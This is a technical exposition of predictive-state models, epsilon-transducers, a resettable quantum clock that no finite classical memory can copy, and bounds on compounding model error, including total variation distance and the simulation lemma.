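Two histories belong to the same class if they give the same outcome probabilities for every future sequence of actions. Each class is a *predictive state*. The transducer that uses these classes as its memory states is the ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer), which Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield introduced in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). Its outcomes are random, but the current predictive state, the action and the outcome together determine the next predictive state.

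In the coin box, each report of "heads" multiplies the odds that the coin shows heads by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "tails" divides them by 9. After k more "heads" than "tails" since the last flip, the odds are 9ᵏ to 1. The next look therefore returns "heads" with probability

(0.9 × 9ᵏ + 0.1) / (9ᵏ + 1)

The probability that "heads" comes next is 0.5 when k, the surplus of "heads", is 0. It rises to 0.82, 0.890 and 0.899 as k goes from 1 to 3, and approaches 0.9 without reaching it. A surplus of "tails" gives 0.18, 0.110 and so on towards 0.1. Each surplus gives a different probability, so each is a separate predictive state, and there are infinitely many. Baltieri and colleagues prove the same for their version of the box at any noise level between 0 and ½.

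The box generates its behaviour with two states, but predicting that behaviour takes infinitely many. The coin always has a definite face, but the outcomes give only partial evidence of which one, so a predictor has to keep track of how strong that evidence is.

The difference matters for the encoder, which sets the model's memory from a real history. The encoder must put the two-state model into the heads-up state with probability 9ᵏ/(9ᵏ + 1), so it has to track k even though the model doesn't.

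A program can represent an infinite number of states with a single counter, which goes up by one at "heads", down by one at "tails" and back to zero at "flip". After 1,000 steps the counter fits into 11 bits, while the full history takes almost 1,600 bits.

Limiting the counter would make the model unfaithful, even though the probability of "heads" on the next look differs by only about 1 in 70,000 between surpluses of 5 and 10. Suppose the counter stops at 5 when the true surplus is 10, and ten reports of "tails" follow. The true surplus is now 0, so the next look returns "heads" with probability 0.5, but the counter is at −5 and the model gives about 0.1. Such a run is extremely rare, but a faithful model must match the environment after every reachable history.

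### The smallest model that follows from the past

Rosas and colleagues call a model *predictive* if its memory holds no information about future outcomes beyond what the history contains. They prove that merging the equivalent states of any predictive model produces the ε-transducer. Each state of such a model must make the same predictions as every history that can lead to it, so all those histories belong to the same predictive state. The model may still use several states where one predictive state would do.

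Bayesian beliefs are the most familiar example. An agent that knows the matrices of a hidden-state model can calculate the probability of each hidden state after any history. It multiplies the row of weights by the matrices and rescales the result to add up to 1. Rosas and colleagues prove that a machine whose memory states are these beliefs behaves the same as the original model, provided its first belief matches the starting distribution.

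Beliefs can still differ in ways that don't affect predictions. In the three-state model of the coin box, the starting belief is that the coin is certainly undecided. After one "heads" and one "tails", the belief is that the coin is equally likely to be heads up or tails up. Both beliefs give the same predictions for every future, so they merge into a single predictive state, with a surplus of 0. Two agents with very different ideas about what is inside the box would arrive at the same ε-transducer if both predicted perfectly and discarded every distinction that didn't affect their predictions.

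A *predictive state representation* describes a history by the predicted results of tests instead of by hidden states. Tests are short future experiments, such as "if I look twice, will I get heads both times?" Baltieri and colleagues explain that practical versions usually rely on a finite set of core tests, while the ε-transducer distinguishes histories using every possible test.

The coin box needs just one core test. Let q be the probability that the next look returns "heads". The chance of "heads" twice in a row turns out to be q − 0.09, and dividing it by q gives the new probability after one "heads":

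q becomes 1 − 0.09/q after "heads"

q becomes 0.09/(1 − q) after "tails"

q becomes 0.5 after "flip"

Two reports of "heads" raise q from 0.5 to 0.82 and then to 0.890, as before. These rules model the coin box completely and accurately without referring to a coin.

The number of predictive states also depends on which futures the model must cover. Baltieri and colleagues' environment has infinitely many predictive states, but their controller never holds the bit for more than two steps in a row, so the two running together have only five. A model of the environment that covers only the actions this controller can take has six, one of which signals an action outside that range.

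Even a small hidden-state model can have a very complex ε-transducer. Rosas and colleagues note that its infinitely many beliefs may form fractal patterns. They connect the ε-transducer to work by Shai and colleagues, who found that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, represent the geometry of such beliefs in their internal activity.

### Size against interpretability

The drawer box has five predictive states, one for the start and one for each of the four possible reports, because only the latest report matters. Its smallest models of each type therefore all differ in size:

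| Model | Coin box | Drawer box | What a memory state stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Unlimited | Unlimited | Everything that has happened |
| ε-transducer | Unlimited | 5 | Everything the past reveals about the future |
| Smallest ordinary transducer | 2 | 4 | A possible hidden condition of the environment |
| Smallest generalised transducer | 2 | 3 | Often nothing identifiable |

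Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. A generalised transducer can have the fewest states, but negative weights make those states hard to interpret. An ε-transducer may be much larger, but each of its states has a clear meaning, and together they set the limit of what any agent could learn through the interface. That makes it a useful reference for studying what an agent has learned.

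Counting states makes generalised transducers look somewhat better than they are. An ordinary four-state model of the drawer box needs two bits to store its current state. The three-state generalised model has to store a list of weights. That list takes five different values during a simulation, one for each predictive state, so the model needs more working memory than the four-state one.

Rosas and colleagues also give an example in which the robot remembers only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. This predicts the colours correctly during the first pass through the deck. After that, the colours repeat in the same order, so a faithful model has to remember the order too. A summary can therefore be sufficient to predict the next outcome for a long time without being a predictive state.

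Some models have memory that contains far more information about the future than the past reveals. Rosas and colleagues describe an extreme case, "Sunef the prophet", the reverse of Funes. Before the first action, this machine draws an outcome for every possible sequence of actions and stores the outcomes in a tree. It then reads out the branch that the agent's actions select, with no further randomness. For 20 steps in the coin box, the tree has about two million entries. No policy could distinguish this machine from the real box, even though the machine's outcomes are all fixed in advance.

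### Running a model backwards

After an accident, investigators know how things ended and want to find which earlier conditions led there. A transducer that runs backwards would help them. Given the later memory state and the action, it would sample the outcome and the earlier memory state. Repeating this from a dangerous final state would produce examples of how the environment could have got there, and might show when the danger became hard to avoid.

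Rosas and colleagues prove that this works only if, once we know the later memory state and the action that led to it, none of the other actions gives any further information about the earlier memory state.

The coin box meets the condition. If the action was "look", the earlier face was the same as the later one. If it was "flip", the earlier face was heads or tails with equal probability, whatever the agent had done before. But if someone places the coin heads up at the start instead of tossing it, the face before the first flip is certainly heads, while the face before any later flip is equally likely to be heads or tails. The earlier actions now matter, so the model is no longer reversible.

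Rosas and colleagues use a deck of cards as an example of a model that can't run backwards, because the robot can shuffle it. By their condition, this is true if the deck starts in a known order, but a deck that starts thoroughly shuffled is reversible for the same reason as the fair coin. If the robot can only move cards from top to bottom or from bottom to top, the model is reversible however the deck starts, because each move can be undone exactly.

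Other environments are irreversible for a more basic reason. If each outcome repeats the agent's previous action, a machine running backwards would have to produce the outcome before receiving the action it repeats. By contrast, Rosas and colleagues show that models without actions are always reversible.

An investigator with a complete log of actions and outcomes does not need a reversible model, because Bayes' rule gives the probability of each earlier hidden state from that log. If the log of a coin box shows three reports of "heads" and then a flip, the probability that the coin showed heads at the start is 729/730.

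Such an answer still depends on the mechanism the investigator assumes. The same log can imply one probability for the coin's earlier face in box A and another in box B, so the investigator also has to know which box produced the log.

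## An environment that no finite memory can copy

The resettable clock of Lumbreras and colleagues has rules that fit into a few lines, but no transducer with finitely many states can reproduce it. An agent can record everything relevant about its history as a single whole number.

### A clock with a hidden lifetime

After every reset, the clock draws a hidden lifetime L, a whole number from 0 upwards. If the agent keeps choosing "Wait", the clock returns "Tick" L times and then "Break", which resets it. The clock's age, t, is the number of ticks since the last reset. An agent that counts the ticks always knows t but never knows L in advance.

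The other two actions both reset the clock. "Maintain" represents preventive maintenance and ends the run at a fixed cost, without revealing whether the clock would have ticked again. "Probe" is a bet on the next tick. It returns Tick or Break with the same probabilities as Wait, and the clock resets either way.

The probability of a lifetime of n ticks, for n of 1 or more, is

Pr(L = n) = λⁿ sin²(nα/2)

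and a lifetime of 0 takes the remaining probability. The number λ (lambda) is above 0 and at most ½, and makes long lifetimes rare. The angle α (alpha) must not be a rational multiple of π. Lumbreras and colleagues use λ = 0.4 and α = π/√2, which is about 127 degrees, for their numerical example.

Once the clock has reached age t, the chance of one more tick is

S(t) = Pr(L ≥ t + 1) / Pr(L ≥ t)

In the example, it starts like this:

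| Age t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(t) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The jump at age 3 occurs because sin²(3α/2) is only 0.036, which makes a lifetime of exactly 3 very unlikely. A clock that has ticked three times therefore nearly always ticks a fourth time.

Adding up the lifetime probabilities gives S(t) = f(tα) from age 1 onwards, where f is a smooth function that repeats after every full turn. The angle tα is like the position of a hand on a dial that turns by α at each tick. S(t) depends only on where the hand points, and ranges between λ² and 1 (0.16 and 1 in the example). Since α is not a rational multiple of π, the hand never points in exactly the same direction twice.

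### Rewards and the decision margin

In the main construction, the rewards make the agent choose between betting and maintaining. With their one adjustable constant set to 0.1, Maintain gives −0.1, Probe gives 0.5 after a Tick and −0.5 after a Break, and Wait always gives −1.1.

The expected reward of Probe is therefore S(t) − 0.5, which exceeds that of Maintain by S(t) − 0.4. Both actions reset the clock, so the future is worth the same after either, and their action-values differ by this same amount for every discount factor. Probe is best when S(t) is above 0.4, and Maintain is best when S(t) is below 0.4. Wait is never best, because no later bet can make up for the reward lost by waiting.

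The *decision margin* after a history is the action-value of the best action minus that of the second-best. For the clock, it is the distance between S(t) and 0.4, which is 0.53 at age 3 and 0.04 at age 5.

A model will choose the right action if its error on every action-value is less than half the true margin. Even if it underestimates the best action and overestimates the rival, the two errors add up to less than the margin. At age 3, a model could be wrong by 0.26 on both actions and still choose Probe. At age 5, errors of 0.02 in opposite directions can reverse the choice. Larger errors don't always change the choice, since adding the same amount to every action-value leaves the ranking unchanged.

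### Why a finite memory settles down

While the agent waits and the clock ticks, a transducer multiplies its row of weights by the same matrix, T(Tick | Wait), at every step. The matrix has no negative entries, so Perron–Frobenius theory describes the effect of applying it repeatedly. If every memory state can reach every other through ticks, the proportions in the row settle into a repeating cycle no longer than the number of states. A machine that steps through three states in order, over and over, has a cycle of length 3. In many machines the cycle has length 1, so the proportions approach fixed values.

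Some memories split into parts with cycles of different lengths. Lumbreras and colleagues handle this by taking the least common multiple of the whole numbers up to the number of states, which is 60 for five states. If we look only at every 60th age, the predictions of any five-state model approach a single number. The same holds for larger models at a wider spacing.

At every 60th age, S(t) keeps moving over its whole range, while the model's prediction approaches one number. A hand that turns by an irrational fraction of a full turn at each step spends, in the long run, equal shares of its time in arcs of equal length, by Weyl's equidistribution theorem. Over 60 steps the hand turns by 60α, which is also an irrational fraction of a turn, so the theorem still applies when we look only at every 60th age.

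The best constant prediction is 0.4, because S(t) is above 0.4 for half of the hand's directions and below it for the other half. Lumbreras and colleagues calculate that S(t) exceeds 0.4 by 0.1660 on average and falls short of it by 0.0816, counting each as zero when it doesn't apply. A constant prediction of 0.4 is therefore wrong by 0.2476 on average, and no finite classical model can have a smaller average error over the whole run.

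We can also see the obstacle geometrically. According to *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019), a process without actions has a finite hidden Markov model (a transducer without actions) only if the memory's possible values fit into a cone with finitely many edges that every update maps into itself. A slice through such a cone is a polygon, and if we turn a polygon about its centre by an irrational fraction of a turn, its corners stick out of the original outline. A disc stays inside its outline when turned by any angle, but it has no corners, so no finite list of memory states can describe it.

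### What Lumbreras and colleagues prove

The proofs follow one run, in which the agent always waits and the clock always ticks. At each age, the action a model would recommend is checked, but the run continues with another Wait whatever that action is.

*Decision loss* measures how bad a recommendation is. It is the true action-value of the best action minus that of the action the model recommends. Recommending Maintain at age 3 has a decision loss of 0.53. The mean decision loss is the long-run average over all ages.

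A model can also fail by scoring choices as nearly equal when they are not. It *loses decision resolution* if its decision margin gets arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily late ages, while the true margin at those ages stays above some fixed positive amount.

Lumbreras and colleagues state that every finite classical model of the clock has an average error of at least some fixed amount Δ (delta) in both its values and its action-values. They also state that every such model either loses decision resolution or has a mean decision loss of at least Δ, in which case it recommends a wrong action at least half of the time. According to their results, a quantum model with a single three-level memory reproduces every value exactly and always recommends optimal actions.

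Δ doesn't depend on the size of the model or on the discount factor. In the numerical example, the formulas give average errors of at least 0.248 in action-values and 0.166 in values, and a mean decision loss of at least 0.082 for any model that keeps its resolution.

The second result has two branches because a five-state model's action-values approach fixed limits when sampled at every 60th age. If the two highest limits are equal, the model's margin approaches zero at those ages. If they differ, the model eventually assigns the highest value to the same action at all those ages, although Probe is best at half of them and Maintain at the other half.

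The first branch is less damaging than it sounds, because a model that loses decision resolution can still choose correctly. Take a model with three memory states, the starting weights (0, 0.440, 0.560), and the matrix

T(Tick | Wait) = (0, 0.176, 0.024 / 0.097, 0, 0.352 / 0.703, 0.048, 0)

If Maintain, Probe and Break return the model to its starting weights, its tick probabilities for ages 0 to 7 are 0.62, 0.35, 0.35, 0.51, 0.35, 0.39, 0.45 and 0.36. Most of these are poor estimates of S(t), but every one is on the correct side of 0.4, so the model leads to the right action at each of these ages. With unrounded entries, it leads to the right action at every age.

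This is possible because Perron–Frobenius theory restricts only the part of the memory that lasts. Another part of this model's memory turns by exactly α at each tick, like the hand on the dial, but also shrinks by about 17 per cent each time. By age 100, the model's margin is less than one billionth. An agent that calculated action-values exactly would still choose correctly, but one that estimated them by simulation would need around 10¹⁸ runs to detect the difference.

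### Fitted models and hand-built ones

Lumbreras and colleagues also fitted classical models with 5, 50 and 500 memory states to the values of S(t) for ages 0 to 1,000. The larger models stayed close to S(t) until later ages, but the predictions of all three eventually approached a constant, and the share of ages with a wrong recommendation approached one half.

In a further set of fits, more memory did not always lead to better decisions. The models with 18 and 479 states ended up predicting about 0.407, so they recommended Probe forever, at an average loss of 0.0816. The model with 100 states ended up at 0.383, so it recommended Maintain forever, at an average loss of 0.1660. The fitting procedure rewarded accurate predictions regardless of which side of 0.4 the final prediction was on.

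These fits are weak evidence about what a memory of a given size can do. The procedure weighted each age by how often it occurs, and in this clock ages 0 to 10 carry more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, so errors at later ages had almost no effect on the fit. The search could also miss the best model, and the reported models are only the best of ten attempts at each size.

A plain counter does better than the fitted model. With N memory states, it stores the ages 0 to N − 1 and gives exactly the right probability at each, then stays in its last state and repeats its last prediction. With 100 states each, the counter is exact up to age 99, whereas the fitted model gradually diverges from S(t).

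Another hand-built model replaces the clock's angle with a nearby rational one. In the example, α is 0.353553 of a full turn, and the fraction 35/99 is 0.353535. A model that cycles through 99 states, plus one for the reset, therefore turns its hand by almost the right amount at each tick. The error reaches a tenth of a turn only after about 5,500 ticks. In general, the number of ticks for which such a model stays accurate grows with the square of its size. Its recommended actions, too, are eventually wrong half of the time.

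The memory sizes in these comparisons are also tiny by the standards of ordinary computers. A memory with 500 states fits into nine bits. A 64-bit counter has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and if the clock ticked a billion times a second, the counter would last more than 500 years.

### A quantum memory with three levels

A qutrit is a quantum memory with three levels, and it can be in a combination of them. Three complex numbers, called amplitudes, describe the combination, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of finding the memory at the corresponding level. Because amplitudes can be negative or complex, an operation can rotate the memory's state by any angle while the probabilities stay non-negative.

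In the clock model, a reset puts the memory into the third level with probability 0.54, and the next Wait then always returns Break. With probability 0.46, the reset puts the memory into a combination of the first two levels that always produces at least one Tick.

Each Tick after a Wait then turns the phase, the angle between the first two amplitudes, by α. Because a turn alone would leave the chance of another Tick at λ forever, Lumbreras and colleagues distort the amplitudes before the turn and reverse the distortion after it. This makes the chance of a Tick depend on the phase. The reversal at one Tick cancels the distortion at the next, so t Ticks amount to one distortion, a turn by tα and one reversal. One choice of distortion size gives S(t) exactly.

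This model is exact, so every policy has the same value in it as in the clock. The agent doesn't need quantum equipment of its own, because the actions, observations and rewards are ordinary data.

The qutrit's states at different ages generally overlap, so no measurement could reliably read its age, as one could with a counter. An ordinary computer could imitate the qutrit by storing the amplitudes as numbers. But a program that stores a fixed number of digits has finitely many memory states, so the impossibility result applies to it too. Rounding errors would eventually spoil its predictions, though adding digits can delay this for any length of time.

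*Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process* (Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter, 2022) traces the clock to examples that Fox and Rubin published in 1968 and Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni in 1970. Those examples, which have no actions or rewards, have outcome probabilities of finite rank, so a generalised transducer with finitely many states can reproduce them, but no finite hidden Markov model can.

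Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, presented a well-known related example, the probability clock. As he explains in *An improved probability clock* (2012), one of its two outcomes rotates a vector in three-dimensional space and the other returns the vector to its starting point. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) uses Jaeger's example to show that partially observable Markov decision processes with finitely many states can't model every system of finite rank.

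Fanizza and his co-authors found the qutrit version of the older process, which the new model adapts. They also constructed processes of finite rank that no finite quantum memory can reproduce. A finite quantum memory can reproduce this clock because the clock is built on a rotation, but there may be other environments that neither classical nor quantum models with finite memory can reproduce.

### How much the impossibility matters

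Runs very rarely reach late ages. In the numerical example, about one run in 170 million reaches age 20, even if the agent only waits. The probability of reaching age 500 is about 10⁻¹⁹⁹. Long runs are rare in every clock of this family because λ is at most ½. Even when λ = ½, fewer than one run in 500,000 reaches age 20.

An optimal agent that starts from a reset never gets past age 0. With the main rewards, Wait is never the best action, so the agent probes, resets the clock and probes again. A model with a single memory state, which always gives Tick a probability of 0.46, would lead it to the same decisions.

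Lumbreras and colleagues show that finite models fail even when Wait is not a bad action. Under a second set of rewards, Probe is never best, and the optimal action switches between Wait and Maintain as the clock ages. Each is the only best action at infinitely many ages. But Maintain is the only best action at age 0, so an optimal agent that starts from a reset stays at age 0 under these rewards too.

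The errors matter to an agent that reaches a late age in some other way, such as by exploring or following a poor policy. Lumbreras and colleagues warn that a sophisticated adversary could exploit these errors. An adversary in this environment could persuade an agent to keep waiting but couldn't make the clock tick.

A small counter is almost perfect when judged from a reset. A counter with 20 states makes its first error at age 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, its errors change the value of any policy by at most about a millionth of the largest reward, because the agent is very unlikely to reach that age.

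Lumbreras and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they give every age along the run the same weight, however improbable it is. They argue that decisions after rare histories can be critical for safety, as with the pedestrian and the car. This is a good reason not to weight errors by frequency alone. But their measure is a limit over infinitely many ages, so no finite stretch of ages affects it. Being right at its first 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ages does not improve a 64-bit counter's score. Even on roads where pedestrians are rare, a car meets them within its working life, which is a finite stretch that the measure ignores.

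The result also depends on α/π being irrational, which no finite experiment can establish. Fanizza and colleagues note that when α/π is rational, the older process has a finite classical model with as many states as the fraction's denominator in lowest terms. Changing α in the example by 0.005 per cent, to 70π/99, would give it a 99-state model.

The impossibility theorem is therefore best read as a statement about exact copies and about values after histories of unlimited length. It shows that in some environments, no finite amount of classical memory can make a model accurate after every history. It gives no reason to expect a finite-memory model to perform poorly in an environment where long runs are this rare.

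Lumbreras and colleagues leave open how their result carries over to learned models and to quantum hardware with realistic noise and a limited number of measurements. Fanizza and colleagues studied noise in a version of the older process that needs only two quantum levels. They proved that if finite classical models exist for the noisy process at every angle, the largest of them must grow as the noise shrinks. Cutting the noise to a hundredth multiplies their lower bound on the number of states by ten. The bound applies to exact classical models, and they leave open whether a similar one holds for approximate models.

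*Provable superior accuracy in machine learned quantum models* (2021) reports on learned quantum models of renewal processes, which are clocks without the agent's actions. On one of IBM's noisy quantum computers, such a model was still more accurate, by 2.12 standard deviations, than any classical model with a memory of the same dimension could be. But the comparison fixed the size of the classical memory, which is easy to enlarge.

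*Learning Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2017) reports an attempt to learn a probability clock from the data it generates. Hidden Markov models fitted the data poorly, but the paper's learning algorithm found a simple quantum model that predicted as well as the original. The test favoured the quantum learner because the data came from a quantum model of the same type. It also involved no choice of actions.

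## How small errors add up over many steps

Most learned models are at best close to faithful. If a model's probabilities are slightly wrong at every step, its probabilities for a whole run may be badly wrong. To measure how much the errors add up, we need a distance between probability distributions.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, also writes it as half the sum of the differences over all outcomes:

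d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The memoryless model of the coin box gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each at every look. After one report of "heads", the true probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, so the distance for the next look is ½ × (0.32 + 0.32) = 0.32.

If a fair coin decides whether we see the next outcome of the real box or of the model, the best possible guess about its source is right with probability (1 + d)/2, which is 66 per cent here. Kiefer mentions that such distances can be used in checking systems for faults. If two models are within distance b of each other, an engineer who has calculated the probability of a failure in one knows it to within b in the other.

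The *overlap* is one minus the distance, which equals the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68.

### From one step to many

Suppose that after every reachable history and for every action, the model's probabilities for the next outcome are within distance e of the true ones. A method called coupling shows how far apart runs of T steps can be. It generates a run of the environment and a run of the model side by side, using shared random numbers to make them agree as often as possible. Each run on its own must still follow the probabilities of the environment or model that it represents.

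For a single outcome, the best coupling makes the two machines disagree with probability equal to their distance. *Parameter estimation in branching processes with almost sure extinction* (2020) restates this standard result. In the example, the machines return "heads" together with probability 0.5 and "tails" together with probability 0.18. With the remaining probability of 0.32, the real box returns "heads" and the model returns "tails". The real box therefore returns "heads" with total probability 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82, and the model with probability 0.5, as required.

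For a longer run, we repeat this at every step. As long as the two runs agree, the policy has the same history in both and can take the same action in both. The next outcomes then agree with probability at least 1 − e. After T steps, the runs still agree with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. An event can happen in one run and not in the other only if the runs have disagreed somewhere, so the distance between runs of T steps is at most

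1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

for any policy. The last column of the table gives the cruder bound eT, which simply adds up the errors.

| Steps | Bound for e = 0.1% | Bound for e = 1% | Simple sum for e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% | 500% |

Some models are as bad as the bound allows. If a website never crashes, but every page load in a model of it has a 1 per cent chance of crashing, then the probability of at least one crash over 100 page loads is 0 on the real site and 63.4 per cent in the model.

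Other models with the same one-step error stay much closer to the environment. If the environment tosses a fair coin at every step and the model's coin lands heads with probability 0.51, e is again 1 per cent, but the distance over 100 tosses is only about 8 per cent. The distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses at first, and reaches 68 per cent after about 10,000 tosses.

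The errors partly cancel in the sequence "heads, tails", which has a probability of 0.25 in the environment and 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499 in the model, so the overlap is 0.2499. The step-by-step coupling multiplies the smaller probabilities at each toss, which gives only 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245. *On maximal agreement couplings* (Völlering, 2016) proves that there is always a coupling that keeps the full overlap. Under this coupling, the chance that the runs have disagreed by any given time equals the distance between them up to that time, which is the lowest chance any coupling can achieve.

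The distance between whole runs can't fall as the runs get longer, because a longer run contains the shorter one. But the model's later predictions may become accurate again. In the coin box, for example, a model that has miscounted the reports predicts correctly after the next flip.

### When errors shrink and when they grow

Total variation distance doesn't measure how far a wrong prediction is from the true outcome. If a robot arm always stops at 30.0 centimetres and its model always predicts 30.1, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, although the prediction is off by only a millimetre. For such predictions, the size of the error is more informative.

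*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds this size for latent-state models without randomness, in which the state is a list of numbers. The model and the environment start in the same state and receive the same actions. At each step the model adds a new error of at most ε. The environment's own rule may also pull nearby states together or push them apart. Let L be the largest factor by which the rule can multiply the gap between two states. Then

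next gap ≤ ε + L × present gap

and after k steps the gap is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01, the gap after 100 steps is at most 0.1 if L is 0.9, 1 if L is 1, and 1,378 if L is 1.1. A marble rolling to rest in a bowl behaves like the system with L = 0.9, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it started. A pencil balanced on its tip behaves like the one with L = 1.1, because the slightest difference in its angle decides which way it falls.

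*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes the same pattern but takes L from the learned rule instead of the true one. The argument then only requires the model's errors to be small at the states of the real run, and an engineer can measure those errors on recorded data. If L comes from the true rule, the errors must be small at the states the model predicts, which may include states that nobody has recorded.

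Researchers call this build-up *compounding error*, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists it among the field's open challenges. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so an L above 1 doesn't prove that a model will go wrong. For example, a pencil that has already fallen over no longer magnifies small differences, but L stays the same because it is the worst case over all states.

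### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

The *simulation lemma* uses a model's one-step error to bound the error in a policy's value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to work by Kearns and Singh on how agents should explore. The paper states the lemma for environments with an observable state, but the argument also covers environments like the coin box if we treat the history as the state.

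Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that the model gives the right expected reward for each action and is wrong only about what happens next, by at most e. Let D be the largest difference, over all histories, between the policy's value in the model and its value in the environment.

The expected next reward is the same in both machines, so the whole difference comes from the value after the next step, which counts for γ times as much. It has two sources. The model may send the agent to the wrong next history. This affects at most e of the probability, and values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so it contributes at most e/(1 − γ). Even after the right next history, the model's value may be wrong by up to D. Therefore

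D ≤ γ × (e/(1 − γ) + D)

and solving for D gives the simulation lemma:

D ≤ γe/(1 − γ)²

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the lemma allows an error of up to 99 in the value of a policy, when the largest possible value is 100. It therefore doesn't rule out a model that is 99 per cent right at every step but almost completely wrong about the policy's value.

Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic. The lemma in effect allows the model's distribution to drift by another e at every step without limit. After 100 steps the drift would add up to 1, and after 200 steps to 2, although no probability can be wrong by more than 1. They track the overlap instead, which is still at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. The expected reward at that point can therefore be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ. Adding up these errors with their discounts gives

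D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the result is 49.7. The two bounds nearly coincide when e is small and separate as it grows:

| One-step error e | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The original lemma stops being informative once e is about as large as 1 − γ, because the error it allows then exceeds the largest possible value. With a longer planning horizon, this happens at a smaller e. At Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, the largest possible value is 333. If e is 0.01, the original lemma allows an error of 1,108, while the tight bound allows 256.

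No general bound can improve on Lobel and Parr's, because they give an example that reaches it. In the example, a job pays 1 at every step forever, but in the model it ends with probability e at each step and pays nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and e = 0.01, the job is worth 100 in reality and 50.3 in the model. The chance of losing the job reduces its value as much as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 would.

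If the expected rewards can also be wrong by up to 0.01 each, the tight bound rises only slightly, to 50.3. Lobel and Parr also cover undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps. Over 100 steps with e = 0.01, the original method bounds the error at 49.5 out of 100, and theirs bounds it at 36.6.

These are upper limits on the error in a policy's value, and that error may be zero even when the total variation distance is large. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe an environment with a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static produces whole runs that differ greatly from the real ones, but it gives the correct value for every policy that ignores the television. They argue that matching whole runs is infeasible in large environments and wastes the model's capacity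 on such details. A faithful model still has to reproduce the static, because some policy might react to it.

### Average error and worst-case error

In all these bounds on probabilities and values, e is the largest error after any history. Training usually minimises the average error over recorded histories, which can be much smaller.

The limited counter for the coin box can give very different probabilities from the real box. Suppose the counter stops at plus or minus 3, and the box reports "heads" ten times and then "tails" six times. The true surplus of heads is then 4, so the next look returns "heads" with probability 0.90. The limited counter stopped at 3 during the heads and then fell to −3, so it gives "heads" a probability of 0.10.

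Such histories are rare. For an agent that only looks, the model's long-run error averages about 0.003 per look, and the counter is at the wrong end of its range about once in 600,000 looks. The model would get an excellent score on a test of typical histories, although its worst error is 0.80.

For a fixed policy, the model's average error is often a better guide than its worst-case error. The distance between the distributions over runs in the environment and in the model is at most the sum of the average errors at each step, where each average is over the histories that the policy meets in the real environment. To show this, we can use runs that start in the environment and switch to the model partway through. Moving the switch one step earlier changes the distribution over runs by at most the average error at that step, and moving it from the end of the run to the beginning replaces the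 environment with the model entirely. For 100 looks, the sum gives a limit of about 0.34, while the worst-case formula with e = 0.80 gives 0.99 after three looks.

But that average is calculated for the policy that produced the histories. Suppose an environment has 100 levers, none of which ever gives a reward, and a model is right about 99 of them but predicts a reward of 1 for every pull of the last one. For an agent that pulls levers at random, the model's average error is 1 per cent. An agent trained in the model will pull the last lever every time. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a return of 100 for this agent, but its return in the real environment is 0.

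Dann and colleagues warn that a model may be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a policy learns to revisit. Reinforcement learning makes such failures likely, because it searches for behaviour that earns a high return in the model, even when that return comes from the model's mistakes.

They propose training the model against an adversary, a policy that looks for the largest gap between its value in the model and its value in reality. The model then learns to reduce that gap. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered for the task by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The adversary would have a harder job in the coin box, because an agent can't make the box return six false reports in a row and can only keep looking until that happens.

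### How hard it is to compute the distance

Calculating the distance between the two machines can be difficult even with a complete description of both. The known results are for finite hidden Markov models, the case with only one action. The coin box becomes such a model if we remove the "flip" action.

A program can check efficiently whether two such models are equal, meaning that their distance is 0. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) explains that two models are equal if they give the same probability to every sequence whose length is twice the total number of states. There are exponentially many such sequences, but the program needs only a linearly independent set of their rows of probabilities, as with the canonical dimension of a transducer. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the models.

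Chen and Kiefer also found a polynomial-time method to check whether the distance over endless runs is exactly 1. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2016) prove that the distance is 1 if and only if a single, sufficiently long record can identify the model it came from to any desired level of confidence. The chance of a wrong answer then falls exponentially with the length of the record.

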